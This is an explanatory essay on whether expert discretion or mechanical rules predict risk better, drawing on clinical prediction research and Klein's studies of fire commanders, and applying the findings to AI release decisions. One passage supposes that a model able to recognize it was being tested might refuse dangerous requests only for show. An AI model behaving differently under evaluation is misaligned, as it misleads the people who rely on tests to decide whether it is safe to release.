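# Expert Discretion and Mechanical Rules in Judging Risk, and What the Evidence Means for AI Release Decisions

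## What counts as judgment, what counts as a rule, and how accuracy is measured

A person judging a risk can weigh the evidence in their head or apply a fixed rule to it. Researchers have compared the accuracy of the two methods since the 1920s, mostly on questions such as whether a parolee will reoffend or a patient will recover. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same kind of decision. Before a company releases a new model, a person or small group there (the delegate) has test results, specialists' opinions and a written company policy, and must say whether the model is safe enough. The delegate could follow the policy to the letter or treat it as one consideration among several. We can compare the accuracy of these two approaches only after establishing which parts of the work are judgment, which are rules, and what counts as a good record.

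Large developers follow roughly the same steps when deciding whether to release a model. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. If they judge that the model has reached it, the company adds safeguards and checks whether they are sufficient. Named people then make the decision. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*). In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra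 was its first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards that followed. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy. The board and a separate trust must also approve the company's risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on how little the model adds to existing risk (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). These arrangements keep changing, and OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

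### Collecting evidence and combining it

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book opened the debate, compared experts with formulas at the point where somebody puts the facts together into a prediction. In 1966 Jack Sawyer objected that this left out half the work. A clinician who interviews a patient is also a measuring instrument, and may be a good one even if the same clinician is poor at adding up the results. Pederson (1974), in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods*, sets out the scheme that Sawyer proposed instead. Collection is mechanical if rules fixed in advance leave no room for judgment, as with a standard test or a personnel record. It is clinical (the field's old word for "by judgment") if it depends on an interview or on watching someone behave. Combination is mechanical if an equation or scoring system does it, and clinical if a skilled person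 decides how much each item should weigh. Crossing the two gives six methods:

| How the evidence was collected | Combined by judgment | Combined by rule |
|---|---|---|
| By judgment | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| By rule | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| Both | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |

A release meeting is a clinical composite if its members discuss automatically scored tests and the impressions of specialists who probed the model, and then form a view. The method would be trait ratings if the same specialists scored the model from one to five on a list of questions and a formula turned their scores into a verdict. People who argue about experts versus rules tend to overlook this second arrangement, in which the experts supply the inputs but have no say in the weights.

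In 1941 Wittman built a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe its 30 items, which psychiatrists rated from case histories and examinations. Some items were nearly factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others were highly impressionistic, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman even set the weights by judgment, after reading earlier studies. The scale was still a mechanical rule because the same ratings always produced the same score, no matter who calculated it.

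*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) reports a more modern case, from breast cancer diagnosis. Six mammography specialists helped to draw up a list of visual features and rated 100 known cases on them, and the researchers fitted a formula to those ratings. Six general radiologists then read 118 other mammograms twice, first in their usual way and months later with the checklist and the formula, which estimated the probability of cancer from their own ratings. At a cutoff where they would wrongly flag 20% of the benign cases, the radiologists found 67 of every 100 cancers unaided and 80 with the help. They examined the images themselves both times, but the second time they had a fixed list of features to look for and a calculation to consult before deciding.

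Robert Holt thought the whole classification misleading because, as Pederson relates his view, people use judgment at every stage, when they decide what outcome to predict, which variables might matter, which instruments to use and how to check the data. Holt also complained that the usual contest was unfair, since the statistician could tune a formula on a first sample of cases while the clinician got no such practice. Campbell and colleagues replied that a clinician who practiced in the way Holt proposed would in essence be using the statistician's method. That answers the complaint about fairness better than the point about judgment, which applies directly to AI. People choose which tests to run on a model, how hard to push it, and where to put the threshold. They may also need judgment to decide whether the model has reached it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned a model able to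 do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic wrote on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So a release rule can combine evidence mechanically and still depend heavily on the judgment of the people who supply the evidence.

### Where rules come from

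Mechanical rules also differ in their origin. An actuarial rule takes its weights or cutoffs from recorded outcomes, as when a car insurer sets premiums from the claims of past drivers. An expert-written threshold is applied just as mechanically, but it comes from an expert's opinion rather than recorded outcomes. A nursery uses one when it sends home any child with a temperature above 38°C because a doctor thought that figure sensible. Holistic judgment has no fixed formula for combining observations. A mechanic uses it when they listen to a used car's engine, look underneath, ask about the last owner and then advise against buying the car.

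The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is clearly actuarial. Its developers took the files of more than 600 men from a maximum-security hospital in Canada, coded about 50 possible predictors, and kept the 12 that together best predicted a new violent offense over an average of seven years after release. Of the men who scored high, 55% offended again, against 19% of those who scored low. Other rules are harder to classify. In a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were present in each case. Experts had said which factors were favorable or unfavorable, and Burgess did not try to find the best weights. AI developers' capability thresholds are closer to rules set by expert judgment, because there are no records of past AI catastrophes to fit them to.

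In one recent survey of clinicians, *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, 80% of respondents said they weighed the data using experience and judgment, and about 10% said they combined it statistically.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a clinician looking for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, has only the pressure inside the eye to go on. In an invented example that Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) use in *Better Decisions through Science*, readings under 10 always mean a healthy eye and readings over 40 always mean disease, but anything in between can come from either. If the clinician flags every eye at 20 or above, they catch 90% of the glaucoma. That share, of the truly bad cases that an assessor flags, is the hit rate. They also flag half of the healthy eyes, and that share is the false alarm rate. Raising the cutoff to 35 would spare nearly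 all the healthy people and miss more than half of the sick ones. (Some authors, including Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, use "hit rate" for the share of all cases classified correctly. For rare dangers that is a very different number.)

The hit rate and false alarm rate therefore depend both on how well an assessor can tell the cases apart and on how much evidence they want before raising an alarm. To separate the two, Swets and colleagues plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff and measure the area under the resulting ROC curve. This area is the probability that an assessor shown one bad case and one good case correctly picks out the bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The general radiologists in the mammography study scored 0.81 unaided. The formula alone, applied to their ratings, scored 0.85, and the radiologists who had seen its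 estimate scored 0.87.

Many of the older comparisons instead report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Grove and Meehl treat a gap between 50% and 60% of cases correct as equivalent to one between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57, and count anything smaller as a tie. Correlation doesn't show whether estimates are consistently too high or too low. If an assessor overstated every risk by ten percentage points, the estimates could still correlate perfectly with the true risks.

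An assessor is well calibrated if, among all the systems to which they give a 5% chance of causing serious harm, about 5 in 100 do so. But good calibration doesn't guarantee useful assessments. If 1 in 100 systems causes serious harm, an assessor who gives every system a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no help in choosing between them.

Whichever measure they use, researchers need to find out afterwards which cases were bad, independently of the assessor being tested. Swets and colleagues warn that even medicine does this imperfectly. Pathologists examine tissue mainly from patients already suspected of having cancer, and doctors infer that the rest are healthy if they go years without symptoms.

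### A worked example

The last concept is the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. Meehl and Rosen (1955) complained that psychologists who published tests almost never reported it, so readers could not tell whether a test produced more correct decisions than the base rate alone. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had also noticed colleagues confusing the chance that a sick person shows a sign with the chance that a person who shows the sign is sick.

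Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. A sparing assessor, who wants a lot of evidence before objecting, flags 6 of the 10 dangerous systems and 20 of the 990 safe ones, for a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of about 2%. A wary assessor flags 9 of the dangerous systems and 198 of the safe ones, for rates of 90% and 20%. Despite the higher hit rate, only 9 of the 207 systems the wary assessor flags are dangerous (about 4%), compared with 6 of 26 (23%) for the sparing assessor.

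Percent correct is close to useless for rare dangers. The sparing assessor gets 97.6% of verdicts right, against 80.1% for the other, but a delegate who released all 1,000 systems without examining any would get 99% right. Meehl and Rosen were worried about this problem.

The remedy is to weight each error by the harm it does. Here, needlessly delaying a safe system counts as 1 unit of harm, missing a danger counts as either 10 or 1,000, and a correct decision counts as 0. The comparison should also include releasing every system and delaying every system, the two policies that ignore the evidence.

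| Policy | Dangers missed | Safe systems delayed | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Sparing assessor | 4 | 20 | 60 | 4,020 |
| Wary assessor | 1 | 198 | 208 | 1,198 |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 990 | 990 | 990 |

The sparing assessor is much better if a miss counts as 10 times as bad as a delay, and the wary assessor is much better if it counts as 1,000 times as bad. The two are equal at a ratio of about 59, where the wary assessor's 178 extra delays do as much harm as the sparing assessor's 3 extra misses. Each assessor's skill is the same in both columns, so the ranking changes only because the ratio does.

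In the bottom row, where one miss counts as much as 1,000 needless delays, withholding everything does less harm than relying on either assessor. The wary assessor clears 793 systems, one of them dangerous, and that single miss outweighs the 792 needless delays avoided. To be worth consulting at that ratio, an assessor would have to clear fewer than one dangerous system for every 1,000 safe ones. The setup assumes that delaying 990 useful systems does 990 times the harm of delaying one, and the real harm might well be greater. Still, if misses are harmful enough, withholding everything may be better than relying on even a good assessor.

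A formula that Swets and colleagues take from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of work on electronic signals, gives the best place to set the bar. With correct decisions counted as zero, it reduces to:

*bar = (number of safe systems ÷ number of dangerous systems) × (cost of a needless delay ÷ cost of a missed danger)*

The bar is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is safe. The delegate should hold the system back only when the evidence reaches that ratio. Here the first fraction is 99. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 9.9, and the delegate should release the system unless the evidence points strongly to danger. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the bar falls to about 0.1, and the delegate should hold the system back even when the evidence is several times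 more probable if the system is safe. Swets and colleagues put the bars that people use in practice between about one-fifth and 5, so both of these bars fall outside the usual range.

The threshold for raising an alarm should be higher when the problem is rare and lower when missing it would do more harm. These considerations conflict in aircraft inspection. Missing a cracked wing can kill everyone on board, which argues for grounding a plane on slight evidence. But cracks are so rare that, as Swets and colleagues point out, inspectors who did so would face an unworkable number of false alarms. A threshold that suits one purpose also may not suit another. Laboratories originally set the cutoffs for HIV antibody tests to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. They kept the same cutoffs when they began using the tests to diagnose people, where a false alarm frightens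 someone and sends them for more tests. A developer could make the same mistake by taking a threshold chosen for a trial with a few vetted customers and applying it to a model that anyone can download.

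## The case for mechanical rules

People who favor mechanical rules accept that it can take an expert to collect the evidence. But they argue that once the evidence is in, a fixed formula will usually predict the outcome at least as accurately as an expert, and quite often more accurately. They base this mostly on a long series of studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes.

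Meehl collected the early comparisons of clinicians and formulas in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He was a psychotherapist himself, and in an address soon afterwards he credited clinicians with certain unique powers, though he did not think these showed in prediction. Grove and Meehl report that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of the book's studies, which numbered about 20. (Meehl had originally counted one study in the clinicians' favor, but its statistics had been inflated and it should have counted as a tie.) In 1989 Robyn Dawes and David Faust joined Meehl in presenting the argument to a wider scientific audience in *Science*. They said that a fair comparison should give the clinician and the formula the same data, and should test the formula on cases other than the ones used to build it. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*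 (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993), a later chapter, lists ten areas in which the statistical method had done better.

### A typical contest

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation at predicting the grades of 162 incoming freshmen. The equation used only the student's college aptitude test score and high school record, and a clerk could do the arithmetic (Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). The counselors had both numbers, along with a preliminary interviewer's notes, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory and several further tests of aptitude and achievement. They also had an eight-page form on which the student had written about siblings, hobbies, the books at home and whether there was a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student before classes began.

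For the women, the equation's predictions correlated 0.70 with the grades and the counselors' predictions 0.69. For the men, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.35. These figures come from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which included Sarbin's study in a larger analysis. The counselors also had the additional tests, the form and the interview, but their predictions were no more accurate than the equation's for the women and less accurate for the men.

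This was a reasonably clean test. Both sides predicted for the same students, the counselors knew everything that went into the equation, and the instructors who later gave the grades had no part in the predictions. Other early studies were less clean. Wittman's 30-item scale for electroshock patients correctly identified 90% of the 56 who went into remission and 85% of the 139 who did not improve, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 52% and 49%. But a staff meeting decided how well each patient had done, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier predictions influenced its judgments. That would have helped the psychiatrists, so their true accuracy was probably even lower.

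Burgess's parole study gave a more mixed result. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count of 21 factors at predicting which men would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting which would fail. They were also undecided about a sizable share of the men. Grove and Meehl treat the study as a clear win for the rule, which it was for a parole board mainly concerned with avoiding failures.

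### The pooled results

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled the 136 studies they found on health and human behavior published in English since the 1920s. These contained 617 comparisons between human judgment and mechanical rules. The predicted outcomes included medical diagnoses, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. The judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to medical subspecialists, and the rules ranged from a single cutoff to pattern-recognition software. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. Rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on how the researchers ran the analysis.

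The higher figure matches Grove and Meehl's count of 64 studies in which the rule won, 64 ties and 8 studies in which the clinicians won. They had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but the eight exceptions had no subject or profession in common. They attributed these exceptions to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had.

Nearly half the studies were ties, so it matters how one counts them. Grove and Meehl count them in favor of the rule because rules are cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. That is a good argument for a hospital with thousands of patients, but a developer deciding whether to release a model that was enormously expensive to build will hardly worry about the price of a meeting. For that decision, ties favor neither side,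 and the evidence on accuracy is the 64 studies in which the rule did better and the 8 in which the experts did.

Two later analyses cover narrower fields. One pooled 67 studies, spanning 56 years, that compared mental health practitioners with statistical methods. The statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of studies.

Kuncel and colleagues looked at hiring and university admissions, where the judges are managers, assessors and admissions committees. They found 17 studies with 25 separate samples, and in each they correlated the predictions with how the people later performed.

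| Outcome | Correlation for the rule | Correlation for the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate school grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap is widest for work and training. There is almost no gap in the last row, which covers faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and whether students finished their degrees, though the judges' figure there is based on only 161 students. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer that hires three in ten applicants would lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting people combine the evidence in their heads.

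Results vary a good deal between samples. In one from 1964, with 38 students, faculty ratings predicted later achievement better than the rule did, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54. Both methods also leave most of the variation in job performance unexplained. The rule's correlation of 0.44 means that it accounts for about 19% of that variation, against about 8% for the judges.

### What did not rescue the clinicians

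Grove and Meehl found that experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how clinicians fared against the rule, although many clinicians would expect experience to help them beat it. Experience still has some value, though this finding has sometimes been taken to mean that it has none. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more education or practice were slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, which they translate into a gain of almost 13%. That is small, but it is the same percentage as the advantage of statistical methods in the most stringent of the mental health studies above. An employer should therefore prefer a veteran to a novice, but the veteran may still be less accurate than the formula, since many of the clinicians who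 lost to formulas had years of experience.

Having more information did not help the clinicians either. Grove and Meehl included a study only if both sides had the same information or one side had all of the other's and more. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and they never had less. This makes the results harder to dismiss, because a lack of information can't explain why the clinicians lost. One likely reason the extra information didn't help is that people weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next, and this inconsistency cancels out whatever they gain from an extra fact.

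People tend to trust interviews more than other kinds of extra information. The largest academic study in Kuncel and colleagues' collection, from 1947, covered 3,246 students. Interviewers had the students' ability test scores when they met them, yet their predictions correlated 0.41 with later grades, compared with 0.50 for the test scores alone.

A formula can still use an interviewer's ratings as inputs, an arrangement that Sawyer called trait ratings. Kuncel and colleagues also argue that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. This evidence gives an AI developer no reason to stop asking specialists to probe a model and report what they find. It does count against letting those specialists, or the delegate who reads their reports, act on an overall impression.

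### Objections

Grove and Meehl reply at length to clinicians' many complaints about this research. Some of the complaints are weak, such as the objection that statistics describe groups while the decision concerns one particular patient. No patient would accept that from a doctor who recommended an operation but wouldn't say how many people survive it. Grove and Meehl also imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette and lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The prisoner should care about the odds even though he will pull the trigger only once.

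The prisoner knows the odds, but Grove and Meehl concede that outside this example it can be hard to say which odds apply, because everyone belongs to many groups and each has its own. Meehl, then 75, could look up the death rate for white men of his age. The rate rose if he counted only men with his heart valve problem. It fell again if he counted only those who, like him, were not overweight, had given up smoking and walked five miles a day. Insurers have seen enough deaths to estimate the rates for several of these groups. Nobody has a comparable table for AI models, and it is far from clear which earlier models a new one should be grouped with.

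Other clinicians accept the averages but believe that they personally do better, and some may be right. Grove and Meehl answer that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, no clinician is entitled to assume they are one of them without a record of past predictions to prove it. A delegate at an AI company would find the same demand hard to meet, because a delegate who has approved ten models without a disaster may have excellent judgment or may have had ten models that were safe anyway.

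#### Unfair tasks

Clinicians have also complained that researchers set them unnatural tasks. If they mean that they had too little information, the complaint is mostly mistaken, for the reasons above. The experts in Kuncel and colleagues' studies also knew the jobs and the organizations they were hiring for. Another version of the complaint is that clinicians want to change what happens to a patient rather than predict it. That changes what they have to predict, but they still have to predict which treatment will work best.

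One part of the complaint is valid, because contests that force an answer can't show whether experts can tell which cases are beyond them. In some studies clinicians could reserve judgment on a difficult case while the formula had to produce an answer for everyone. Grove and Meehl rightly excluded these comparisons, because people who can skip the hard cases will look more accurate than they are. But it would be valuable to know whether experts recognize their limits, since in ordinary work "I don't know yet" is often the best answer. A delegate who is unsure about a model can ask for another month of tests or release it to a few customers first.

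#### Rules tested on the data they came from

Suppose an employer fits a formula to the records of 50 past employees. Some of its weights will reflect real causes of good work, and some will reflect accidents, such as two of the best performers having studied geology. The formula will look excellent on those 50 people and do worse on the next 50, so researchers who test it on the original 50 will overestimate how well it predicts the performance of new employees.

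This is a fair criticism of some of the older work. It doesn't apply to Burgess, who fitted no weights, or to Sarbin, who tested an equation on different students from those used to set its weights. Kuncel and colleagues dealt with the criticism by leaving out results for rules built by first checking which predictors worked, and by using a formula to estimate how far a rule's accuracy would drop in a new sample. Under the strictest version of that correction, the rules lost their advantage over judges on two of the five outcomes but did not fall behind on any.

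#### Doctors against diagnostic rules

The evidence most awkward for supporters of rules comes from medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, looked for studies in which doctors and a statistical rule had assessed the same patients for the same disease, and both were checked against an objective test. They accepted a rule only if researchers had tested it on patients other than those used to develop it, so the previous objection does not apply. They found 31 studies of 13 conditions, most often blood clots in the lungs or legs.

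In 41 comparisons, the rule was tested against a doctor's judgment alone. For each one, Sanders and colleagues compared how many patients the rule and the doctors cleared, and how many of the cleared patients turned out to have the disease. The share of missed disease was about the same in 33 of the 41. Within those 33, the rule cleared more patients than the doctors in 7 comparisons, about as many in 16, and fewer in 10. The rule missed more disease in another 6 comparisons. In the last 2 it missed less, but only by flagging more healthy people. The rule did better on both measures in none of the comparisons and worse on both in one.

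In Grove and Meehl's tally, rules won eight comparisons for every one they lost, but Sanders and colleagues found no such advantage. This may be partly because the two reviews used different measures of accuracy. Percent correct and correlation combine all mistakes into one measure, whereas Sanders and colleagues separated missed disease from false alarms. Most of the differences between doctors and rules then looked like differences in the threshold each used for flagging disease. Someone designing a rule may set a low threshold for fear of missing a clot, while a doctor uses a higher, unstated one. If they differ only in threshold, neither is more skilled than the other.

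The studies are not strong. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 as having a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two of the four counts they checked. Some flaws favor the rule. Researchers often applied it to old records, and it was impossible to tell whether they already knew who had been ill. Other flaws favor the doctors, who in many studies filled in a structured form as they examined the patient, which can improve a doctor's own diagnosis.

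The studies of ankle injuries had a different problem. In two of the three, the doctors cleared more patients than the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray, and missed about as many fractures. But in one of those studies the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, and in the other they could order one whenever they liked, so they risked little by judging an ankle unbroken. In a randomized trial in France, where doctors' decisions determined who was X-rayed, emergency physicians X-rayed 99.6% of patients when they used their own judgment and 79% when they applied the rules. The opinions experts give when nothing depends on them may be a poor guide to their real decisions.

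Even with these flaws, the review is good evidence that rules do not always beat trained experts. It does not show how rules affect medical practice, where doctors would consult a rule rather than compete with it. Researchers have been slow to study that effect. *Clinical prediction rules. A review and suggested modifications of methodological standards* (1997) covers 30 rules published in four leading medical journals from 1991 to 1994. The researchers behind the rules had measured the effect on clinical practice for only one.

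### Many similar cases with known outcomes

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) explains Meehl's result by deriving it from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. The derivation assumes that there are only a few possible outcomes, that the facts of each case are machine-readable, and that the score is an average over many cases.

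An invented example shows why those conditions favor the rule. Suppose a parole board has files on 100 men with identical entries for age, offense and previous convictions, and 70 of them offended again. A rule that predicts a new offense for every such man will be right about 70 times in 100. A board member who knows only what is in the file, and expects about 70 of the men to offend again, might name 70 of them but cannot tell which ones to name. On average the member will be right about 49 of the 70 men named (70% of them) and about 9 of the other 30, or 58 in all. Nobody who uses only the file can expect to do better than 70. To beat the rule, the board member would have to know something that is not in the file and be right about what it means. The clinicians who had interviews and additional notes mostly failed to do this.

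The rule gets its 70 right because somebody has already counted the outcomes. Burgess had outcomes for 3,000 parolees. Sarbin's students took similar courses at one college, and all had grades soon afterwards. Even the smallest samples in Kuncel and colleagues' analysis were made up of people who had applied for the same thing and whose later performance was recorded.

A delegate deciding on the release of an AI model has almost none of this. A developer makes only a few major releases a year, and each new model can do things that the last one could not. Its test scores are machine-readable, but a specialist's unease about how it behaved may not be. If the company withholds a model, nobody learns what it would have done. If it releases the model, serious harm may take a long time to appear or may never be discovered.

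Kuncel and colleagues respond to the worry that a formula will go out of date. They point out that the qualities that make a good manager have changed little over the decades, and that a formula keeps most of its accuracy unless a good sign becomes a bad one. That is reassuring about managers, but it is easy to think of factors that could reverse for AI. Refusing to help with a dangerous request is a good sign in a weak model, but it would be less of one in a model that could recognize it was being tested.

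The studies do not establish that a written release policy will judge models more accurately than the people applying it. They don't support relying on those people's unaided judgment either, since experts at best tied with mechanical rules in most of the fields studied. Grove and Meehl predicted, but did not show, that a clinic without a formula could write one from its staff's pooled opinions and probably improve slightly on what the staff were already doing. They also advised clinics to test any borrowed formula by counting its hits and misses over a few hundred cases, which they thought a supervised clerk could do. A developer with ten releases a year would need 30 years to collect 300 cases, and most of those models would no longer be in use.

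## The case for expert discretion

A fire commander at a burning building has no formula for deciding where to send the hoses, and would have no time to use one. The psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying people who work under such pressure, and thinks many of them make very good decisions. People who defend expert discretion believe that long practice teaches experts things they can use but can't easily write down. If that is right, an organization that confines its experts to written rules will lose some of what they know.

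### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it and identified the points where the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 such points across all the interviews.

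The officers rarely thought they had chosen anything. The interviewers had expected to hear about hard choices, and they sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer had recognized a familiar kind of situation and done what it usually calls for. The officers compared options at only 18 points and had to invent a course of action at the other 11. They made nearly four in five of the decisions in under a minute.

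Klein and colleagues called this process recognition-primed decision making. The commander first recognizes the situation as one of a type, such as a fire climbing through a building from the basement. They then know which signs to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do, so one action comes to mind first. They imagine carrying it out in this building and look for anything that could go wrong. If the plan works in their imagination, they give the order. If it nearly works, they alter it, and if they can't fix it, they drop it and imagine the next most typical action, without ever listing the options and ranking them.

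One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The officer first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, but the woman was face down. Turning her over would endanger her and the two firefighters holding her. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back, as tests confirmed the next day. The usual alternative, a strap, had the same drawbacks. Then the officer remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind with a single buckle, and called for one. All this took less than a minute.

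The belt nearly caused a disaster. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it, and luckily a second crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realized only afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been better. Someone who takes the first option that seems workable decides quickly, but may never think of the best one.

Experts can also notice when a situation doesn't fit any type they know. In another incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the main fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and was strangely quiet. The officer didn't know what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer attributed the decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think the officer had noticed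 that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit an ordinary house fire. A written rule can easily leave out this sort of exception.

Fire departments have sensible rules, but a rule to leave when the roof is about to collapse helps only people who can tell when that is. At one factory fire, firefighters reported that the roof felt spongy, and the commander went up to check because every roof feels spongy to a beginner. Klein later made the same point about checklists in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly. People can use a checklist to decide what to do once a condition holds, but in a confusing situation they need expertise to know whether it holds.

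The fire study is much better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. Klein and colleagues did not set out to score the decisions, though they came across some errors of judgment. They also relied on the officers' memories of 32 incidents, 13 of them more than a year old. Experience was of limited use in a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain. The local firefighters had never faced anything like it, made a much larger share of their decisions by deliberation, and eventually brought in consultants.

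### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Research on nurses comes closer to testing accuracy. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. By going through particular cases with them in detail, the researchers identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few of the signs were the opposite of those seen in infected adults. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used similar methods to study how nurses assess babies at risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, and again found knowledge missing from nursing textbooks.

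These nurses clearly knew something, but their accuracy is harder to judge because nurses are likely to remember the babies they were right about. Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses worried about a baby who turned out to be healthy.

Researchers later confirmed the signs of infection with nurses at a second hospital and built a training program around them. This slightly weakens the case for discretion, because a formula can also use a sign once somebody has written it down. Experts have the strongest claim to discretion while they know things that nobody has yet been able to record.

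Written lists can even make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. First reading a list of everything visible in the photograph made trainees more accurate but family doctors and dermatologists less accurate, probably because the list included irrelevant features that the experienced doctors would otherwise have ignored. The radiologists in Swets and colleagues' mammography study improved with a checklist, but specialists had helped choose its features. Forms for experts may simply need to leave out whatever doesn't help.

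### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, had a very different introduction to expert judgment when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. After watching candidates in field tests and interviewing them, he felt sure how each would do in training and in combat. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He read Meehl's book in 1955 and later spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment.

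Klein and Kahneman were therefore natural opponents, but after spending several years trying to establish where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse who sees that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as anyone who sees that a friend is tired. Recognition requires something to recognize and a chance to learn it, so Kahneman and Klein made these their two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

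The first is environmental validity, meaning that the cues available to the expert are reliably linked to the outcome. A building about to collapse very probably shows some warning signs, as does a baby about to fall ill. But a company's share price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it, so a trader has no such cues to learn. Valid cues needn't remove all uncertainty. Good poker players lose many hands they played correctly, but their skill still improves their chances.

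The second condition is prolonged practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice depends on the task. Strong chess players need about a decade to learn the 50,000 to 100,000 patterns that masters recognize on sight, whereas a child can tell dogs from cats after seeing far fewer examples. The first condition can be met without the second. A burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its supports may show signs of danger, but a fire commander who has never seen such a fire won't have learned to recognize them.

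These conditions may also explain why experts did so badly against formulas in the studies that Meehl and later researchers collected. Kahneman and Klein argue that most of those studies concerned outcomes with weak cues, such as whether someone would leave a job. Formulas can detect weak cues that people tend to miss, and they apply them consistently. But the studies did not show clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. Kahneman and Klein also expect formulas to do better on tasks so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention. Skilled people may do as well as formulas on tasks between these two extremes. Medical diagnosis seems to be one of these tasks, since doctors mostly tied with the diagnostic rules that Sanders and colleagues reviewed.

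#### Confidence and the limits of a skill

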